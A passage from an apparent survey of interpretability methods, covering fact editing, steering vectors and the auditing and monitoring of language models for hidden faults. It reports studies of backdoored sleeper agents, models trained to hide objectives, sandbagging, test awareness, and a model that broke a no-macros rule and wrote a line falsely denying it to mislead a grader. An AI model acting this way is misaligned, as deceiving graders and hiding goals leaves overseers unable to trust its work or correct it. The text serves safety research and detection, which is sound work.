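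The update is "rank-one" because it can only move outputs along a single vector, Λ. How far it moves the output for another key k depends on how similar k is to k\*. In an invented two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 3). Then Λ = (−1, 3). The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to k\*, so its output doesn't change. The key (0.8, 0.6) is similar to k\*, so its output moves by 0.8Λ, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 3), which is v\*. The edited model would therefore also place a landmark with that key in Paris.

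### Side effects on related facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", since a model is unlikely to rate these as probable before the edit. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and the last shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, such as other physicists.

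| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The columns match the three tests for a correction, and ROME was the only method in the study that did well on all three.

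On another benchmark, which tests unrelated facts, the fine-tuned model scored 23.2% and the unedited one 24.2%. A developer who checked the correction only on unrelated questions could therefore have missed the damage from fine-tuning.

ROME has side effects that these scores don't measure. After the edit to Pierre Curie's profession, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will fill in plausible new facts that are probably false. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a full correction needs two edits.

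Editing one fact should also change some related answers. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, and testing the model on other landmarks can't show whether it does. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and say they don't intend it as a practical method for large-scale training.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

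ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already predicted correctly, and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best at the layers where it locates the fact.

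The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would succeed. In layer 6, ROME's default for the model tested, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

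Tracing still has some use. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of feed-forward blocks at that token. ROME's default layer for GPT-J also came from averaged tracing results. On this evidence, though, tracing can't pick the best layer for a particular fact.

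The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well, so the exact layer wouldn't matter much. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every block adds to the same running sum, an edit in one layer could override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues left this hypothesis for later work to test.

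A successful edit may be poor evidence that the fact was stored in the place edited. People who only want the edit can skip tracing where the fact is stored. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used ROME to change models' moral judgements at the default layer set by a software library.

### Making a steering vector from contrasting examples

ROME changes a single association, whereas a steering vector is meant to shift a general tendency, such as flattery. Researchers usually compute a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another, as the following example shows with invented two-dimensional numbers.

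| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | (5, 6), (7, 5), (6, 7) | (6, 6) |
| Candid replies | (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 2) | (3, 2) |

The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with v shows how flattering the reply is by this measure, and it averages 8.4 for the first group and 3.4 for the second.

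Suppose the model is about to flatter a user and its activation is (5, 5), which gives a reading of 7. Adding −3.6v moves the activation to (2.84, 2.12) and lowers the reading to 3.4, the average for candid replies. Adding −20v would move the activation to (−7, −11), which is far from any activation in the examples, so the model might well write nonsense.

A fixed shift also affects replies that need no correction. If the activation is already (2, 1), adding −3.6v lowers the reading from 2 to −1.6, again outside the range of the examples. The vector also captures everything that differs between the two groups. If the flattering replies were also longer, subtracting v could make the model's replies shorter as well as more candid.

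### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Early demonstrations of steering rarely included a comparison with simple instructions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with prompting on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model and gave the trained methods at most 144 examples per concept.

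A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), answered the request (r) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, as when a model writes only about the bridge and ignores the request. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five requests and scored it on five others.

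They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection column gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, trained low-rank changes to activations | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, small trained matrices added to the weights | 0.615 | – |
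| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, and SAEs did badly at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose SAE features that detected the concepts better, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. How well a direction detects a concept is evidently a poor guide to whether pushing along it will produce that concept.

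Making the vectors stronger didn't solve the problem. With every steering method, more strength meant replies that answered the request less well.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs. The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE features, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. If a label is wrong, an SAE can steer perfectly towards what its feature represents and still score zero. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. This advantage matters when judging what SAEs have learned, but a developer who only wants the behaviour has no reason to correct for it.

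### Later results that changed the ranking

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, and others mainly affect the output. In one example, strengthening a feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a phrase. As a quick check, they propose strengthening a feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and seeing whether the words associated with it become more likely.

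Keeping only the features that did best on this check gave scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. But the check accounts for only part of the gain, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 before applying it. Dropping a feature also removes its concept from the evaluation, so the filtered scores cover an easier set of concepts than the other methods' scores do.

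Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the poor steering results of SAEs to the labels given to their features. They relabelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and reached scores close to AxBench's result for LoRA. Prompting still did better. Their concepts differed from AxBench's and were probably simpler, since prompting also scored higher than it had on AxBench.

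Training the vector for the task helps more than choosing a better feature. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, which trains a vector to make replies with the concept more likely than ordinary replies when it is added, and less likely when its direction is removed. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further and trained the intervention to imitate a prompt. They found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, unlike an ordinary steering vector. Their method therefore sets the strength separately for each token:

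h̃ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

The ReLU term works like a small probe that decides how much steering the token needs. The best version does this in every layer.

These are the AxBench scores for layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
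| Heyman and Vandeputte's best version | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A white-box method can now beat prompting on this benchmark. The prompting score looks reliable, because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) got 1.079 on the larger model with its own prompts. But the winning method is trained on replies that a stronger model wrote under instruction, and it intervenes in every layer, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to the simple recipe above. On the smaller model, the method's replies were also noticeably less relevant to the request.

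Steering doesn't outperform prompting on every task. On formatting instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections, Heyman and Vandeputte's best method reached 71.9% accuracy on Gemma-2-9B, while prompting reached 85.7%. Some of these instructions contain a number that a single vector can't express. It is also unclear whether the gap closes as models grow. On Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the RePS experiments, prompting scored 1.547 and the best vector scored 1.269.

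### Vectors that work on some inputs and backfire on others

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. If it shifts 60 replies by 2 points in the intended direction and 40 replies by 1 point in the opposite direction, the average shift is still 0.8 points in the intended direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, in many of its datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

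Steering was unreliable partly because models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training examples were balanced. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, reports that the same behaviours were hard to steer in both of the models tested, so the problem lies largely in the dataset. It also reports that vectors generalised best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is when a developer needs them least.

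SAE features also vary in how well they steer a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded features with almost no effect on the output and tried the rest at increasing strengths. In layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features produced no response within the range tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features that correlate best with a behaviour doesn't reliably find the ones that steer it well.

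Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked for a better way to predict which features will work for steering. In *Circuits Updates*, they describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

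The features connect to different later features. The one that had no effect feeds into features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group, and the score was the position of the right one, scaled so that 0 is first and 1 is last:

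normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and lower is better. The usual feature descriptions gave a score of 0.446. Adding the downstream connections improved it to 0.355, which puts the right feature between second and third on average in a group of five. The result is preliminary, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because the test covered only ten groups. For now, developers still have to try a feature to find out what it does.

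### Choosing between prompting, retraining and white-box methods

| Tool | Precision | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High for behaviour that is easy to describe | Extra tokens in every request | Users may override it |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | Can spill over to similar cases | Examples and a training run | Stays in the weights |
| ROME | One fact in one direction, with some spillover | A short computation per fact, and access to the weights | Stays in the weights |
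| Steering vector | Varies by input, and strong settings harm replies | Examples, a search for the right strength, and access to activations | Hard for users to override, but ends when the operator stops adding it |

Extra computation at run time rarely determines the choice of method. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens, which adds up over millions of requests but is trivial for most users. A simple steering vector adds almost no computation, and LoRA adds none if developers merge its matrices into the weights. Preparing examples and checking for damage is usually the larger burden. Fine-tuning needs particular care because, as Heyman and Vandeputte note, it can inadvertently override a model's safety training.

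Steering's clearest advantage over prompting is that it is harder for users to override. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to stop models from producing certain content. Prompting worked better under normal conditions, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B compared with 1.031 for the steering vector. In a separate test with 20 rules, where users told the model to ignore its instructions, the prompt scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734. Prompts were easier to override in larger models, presumably because those models are better at following user requests. On the two smaller models, the vector's advantage depended on the layer, and at one layer in each it did worse than the prompt.

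This protection only works while the operator controls the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the vector. A ROME edit changes the weights themselves, so downloaded copies include it, although *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one change leaves a pattern that can reveal the edited layer.

For most corrections, a developer should start with a prompt, which takes little effort, can be read by anyone, and works better than most alternatives. If the change has to be permanent and there are good examples of the desired behaviour, fine-tuning is the obvious next step. For an outdated fact, putting the current information in the prompt is probably safer than using ROME, because a ROME edit can affect related facts.

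White-box methods are worth the extra effort when prompting has failed, as it did in the hiring experiments, or when users have a reason to get around the prompt. They can also be combined with prompting. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a trained vector to a prompt, accuracy on the formatting instructions rose from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B and from 72.5% to 89.8% on the smaller Phi-3-mini, though the text became slightly less coherent.

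## Auditing and monitoring models for safety

Some faults in a model are hard to notice. A model might behave well in every test and badly in use, or give an innocent reason for a harmful action. To find such faults, developers audit a model for unknown problems before release, monitor it for known problems while it is running, and investigate incidents to find their causes.

The table ranks what matters at each stage, from 1 (most important) to 4.

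| | Auditing | Monitoring | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of possible problems | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Speed | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Few false alarms | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal proof | 2 | 4 | 1 |

These rankings are judgements, and a particular case could change them. An auditor who misses a problem may let it reach millions of users, whereas a false lead wastes a few hours of her time. A monitor has to keep up with everything the model writes, and people will ignore it if it raises too many false alarms, but it can work even if nobody knows why. An investigator has only a few transcripts to study, so she can use slow methods, but a wrong diagnosis leads to a fix that doesn't work.

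### Audits of models with a planted secret

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so it is hard to tell how good an audit is. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names this and the amount of researchers' time audits take as the two main challenges for audits. To test an audit, researchers usually plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditors find it.

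The best-known test of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training of the test's model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that developers often use to score replies when training chatbots. Some preferences were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

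To succeed in the auditing game, teams had to discover that the model was exploiting information it had learned about errors in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Three of the four human teams did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public replication of the model, and say that methods from the game informed later audits of production models.

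Four teams and one model are a very small sample, and the teams can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Later benchmarks therefore use AI agents instead of people, since agents can start afresh each time. The largest, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were also trained, either weakly or strongly, not to confess it.

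The auditor was a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each set-up ran 16 times on each model.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
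| Chat, and a helper that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate with five white-box tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

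Averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, shown only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one of the easiest models to audit, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. With each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but getting the model to write the user's messages did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

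Often the tool produced useful evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those false leads.

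These results depend on the agent as well as the tools, and a stronger agent might make better use of a sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises on its own. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how many faults an auditor finds but not how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. Black-box tools also don't always perform best. In a separate auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

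### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, illustrate it with a model trained to play a word game, in which it must lead the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The procedure is:

1. Run the suspect model on some text and save its activations.
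2. Give the oracle a question, such as what the model's goal is, with a few placeholder tokens in front of it.
3. Replace the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones. The oracle never sees the original text.
4. Read the answer. In this example, the oracle revealed both the goal and the secret word.

Training an oracle requires activations whose content researchers already know. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers instruct a model to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply and save the activation at the end of the instruction. They then train the oracle to answer a question about how the assistant writes its replies, where the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. Karvonen and colleagues added tasks in classification and in predicting the surrounding text, and found that more varied training produced better oracles.

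Training an oracle to predict text makes its answers hard to check, because it can reconstruct the words near an activation and answer from those, as any reader of the text could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that this explained many apparent successes. This matters because an auditor already has the text and wants to know what the model computed but didn't write down. The paper also found that answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details.

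*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but states that the largest gains will probably come from a better training task than predicting nearby text.

Oracles can also miss particular behaviours and concepts. When Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles from a model that already had an unwanted behaviour, the oracles became unreliable at detecting that behaviour in other models. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle failed to name a particular concept even though a linear probe could still detect it in the oracle's own activations. The failing oracle was usually confident, so an auditor could not have relied on its confidence to notice the failure.

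Oracles have done little for auditing agents, which is unsurprising given these faults. According to Barez and colleagues, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen and others, 2026) found no clear gain from giving oracles to agents that explain models' behaviour. In AuditBench, oracles were among the best white-box tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but the black-box tools did better overall.

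### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for known answers. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V reads an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

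loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its description allows a more accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gave 0.3, the FVE would be 0.7. The real systems started at 0.3 to 0.4, after preliminary training on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and reached 0.6 to 0.8. Without this preliminary training, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

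The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the checks matter more than the score. One worry is that the two networks might communicate in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on meaning that survives translation.

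They also checked claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text. Many were false, and further training didn't make false claims less common. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers use both patterns as rules of thumb, but they established them for claims about the text. The patterns might not hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

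A third check tests whether editing a description can change the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description of its activation to a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

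In the final experiment, an auditing agent used the autoencoder to search for the reward-model secret. Agents with this tool found the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They found features for single preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

This is the best result so far for a white-box tool in an audit, with two qualifications. First, when the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the secret, so its descriptions could have reflected its own training on the documents as well as the activation. This isn't a problem for a practical audit, since a developer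 can always start from a copy, but it makes a description weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains. Fornasiere and colleagues' finding is another reason for caution, because starting from the flawed model made the oracle in that study worse at detecting the flaw.

### Whether the model suspects a test

An audit loses much of its value if the model recognises that it is being audited and behaves better as a result. Auditors who read the model's written reasoning will miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda names Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on how his team chooses its research.

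Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express in writing. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

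Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. The model's measured awareness of being tested rose when they steered it towards that idea and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, one chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

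The measure can rank evaluations but can't give the probability that a model suspects a test. It also misses some instances of suspicion. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. An auditor can still use the measure to decide which evaluations to make more realistic before trusting their results.

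### Probes as monitors

Monitoring has to use little compute, which favours linear probes. A probe needs one dot product per token, while building a circuit for each token takes far more computation. Sparse autoencoder features are another option, but in AxBench they were much worse than linear probes at detecting concepts.

The standard demonstration of probing for safety, described by Barez and colleagues, is a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One such model behaved normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gave 2024. To build a probe, they took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed it once by "yes" and once by "no", and used the difference between the average activations as the probe's direction.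 A high reading on a new prompt is a warning that the model may behave harmfully. The probe's AUROC was over 99%, although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

The figure is weaker evidence about present-day monitoring than it appears, because the researchers had planted the behaviour and it switched on completely when the trigger appeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the activations with and without the trigger formed two groups so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. A fault that develops gradually in ordinary training may not produce such distinct groups.

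*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a harder test and reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. One experiment, on models with hidden goals, compares a model's false denial of its own goal with honest answers about goals it doesn't have. This comparison is useful because a probe that reacted to the subject of hidden goals in general would flag the honest answers too. The study also obtained a second reading from an activation oracle, but cautions that the oracle and probe results are not directly comparable.

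Probes can stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that when a monitor no longer tracks its target, it raises no error and flags nothing, just as it would if nothing were wrong. They recommend continuously measuring a monitor's performance on live data. A company could do this by regularly running the monitor on transcripts that people have already judged to be bad.

### When nearly every alarm is false

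As in the hiring example, even a very good detector is usually wrong when it looks for something rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is bad. Among a million conversations, the figures are:

| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

share of alarms that are right = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

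At two minutes each, reviewing the 10,098 flagged conversations would take about 340 hours.

The same detector would work well in an audit. If the auditor's prompts provoke bad behaviour in 100 of 1,000 conversations, the detector flags 99 of those and 9 harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags are correct.

A second check can make the monitor usable if the two make different mistakes. If another detector with the same error rates examined the flagged conversations, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would keep about 98 bad conversations and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the alarms would be right. Two probes on the same layer would probably share many errors, so a language model that reads the transcript, or a person, would be a better second check.

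A probe with an AUC above 99% may still be a poor monitor for rare events, because AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, and such a monitor needs a threshold that raises very few false alarms. Suppose the scores of bad and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.99. If developers set the threshold so that one harmless conversation in 10,000 triggers an alarm, the probe catches only about a third of the bad ones. If 100 conversations in a million are bad, that gives about 33 true alarms and 100 false ones. Developers should therefore report how many bad cases a probe catches at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

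To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 harmless conversations, a company would have to run it on about 30,000 of them without a false alarm.

### Tracing an incident to its cause

An investigator already knows that something went wrong, so the rarity of the failure is no longer a problem. The difficulty is choosing among several explanations that may fit what happened. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe investigations from Anthropic's audits of new models.

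Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" was not needed to produce this reply, since the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions of the model's activations had referred to Russian well before that word. In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language in which the model would reply, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

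The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Such examples would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues. They searched the data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would be the most direct proof, but a specific prediction that proved correct is already good evidence, and it shows the developer what to fix.

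In another case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, which the researchers interpreted as noticing the conflict rather than planning to mislead. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect one another and the output, supported the claim that the model relied on its earlier answer. Both numbers influenced the output, but 491 had more influence. The conclusion about intent is less certain because it rests on the descriptions alone.

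The third case concerns how far an investigator can rely on a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line of code declaring that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions mentioned a grader that the line might mislead.

The researchers used a simpler task with Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether such unwritten reasoning affects behaviour. They asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of one activation so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector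 did. The edit contained no odd or even numbers to copy, so the model's answer evidently depended on what it represented about the reward.

The hint-based tests showed that a model's written reasoning can omit the main reason for its answer. That reasoning is still the obvious place to start after an incident, because it is quick to read and may contain the explanation. But finding nothing suspicious in it isn't enough to end the investigation.

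### "No deceptive mechanism was found"

In practice, an auditor can report only that she found no hidden fault in a model, though she would prefer to report that it has none. How well her finding supports that conclusion depends on how likely she was to find a fault if there was one.

AuditBench allows a rough estimate. Suppose that, before the audit, a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and that the auditor never accuses a sound model. With the best tool in the benchmark, she finds an existing behaviour 58% of the time. If she finds nothing, the probability that the model has one is

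0.5 × 0.42 / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 30%

On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. The same calculation then gives a 44% probability that the behaviour is present after an audit finds nothing, which is only slightly below the initial 50%. Repeating the audit helps only if the misses are random, because tools that can't detect the behaviour at all will miss it on every run.

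White-box searches can also miss a mechanism for deception. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. In another example, a team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none contributes to deception, but a feature with a harmless label still could. The team may also have searched a sparse autoencoder's approximation of the model, which can omit mechanisms that the model has.

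Interpretability tools have sometimes missed the reward-model secret. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier auditing agents succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed when it had not. The researchers' own natural language autoencoder revealed the secret at a layer just before the middle of the model. When they trained one for a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. An auditor who chose the later layer could have honestly reported finding no sign of the hidden objective.

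Complete understanding would solve this, but it is hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving networks far smaller than a language model. One group of researchers explained how these networks learn operations from abstract algebra. A second group found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

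White-box searches can still be useful. Black-box tests can't prove that a behaviour is absent either, and a model that recognises a test may pass it for that reason. A second method is valuable if it finds what the first one misses. In AuditBench, the Petri summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate, but they helped it find a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chatting alone. With the same summaries, it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 by chatting alone. An auditor who used both approaches separately would probably find more than with either one alone. For this reason, Barez and colleagues advise treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

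Auditors should state exactly what they examined. For example, instead of "No deception circuit exists", they should write "We found no deception circuit among the components with the highest 10% of attribution scores". Whoever decides whether to release the model also needs to know how often the same procedure finds faults planted in copies of it. If the procedure finds 19 of 20 planted faults, a null result is some evidence that the model has no such faults, but if it finds only 5 of 20, a null result is very little evidence. Even a rate of 19 in 20 may overstate how well the procedure works, because planted faults are probably easier to find than unintended ones.

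## Scientific understanding, and whether practical goals should come first

Knowing how a model works could make an auditor more confident when she finds no fault in it. Some researchers want that knowledge whether or not it helps an auditor. Understanding, as a purpose, means having an account of the model's computation that correctly predicts what the model does in new cases and how its output changes when somebody alters a part that is important in the account.

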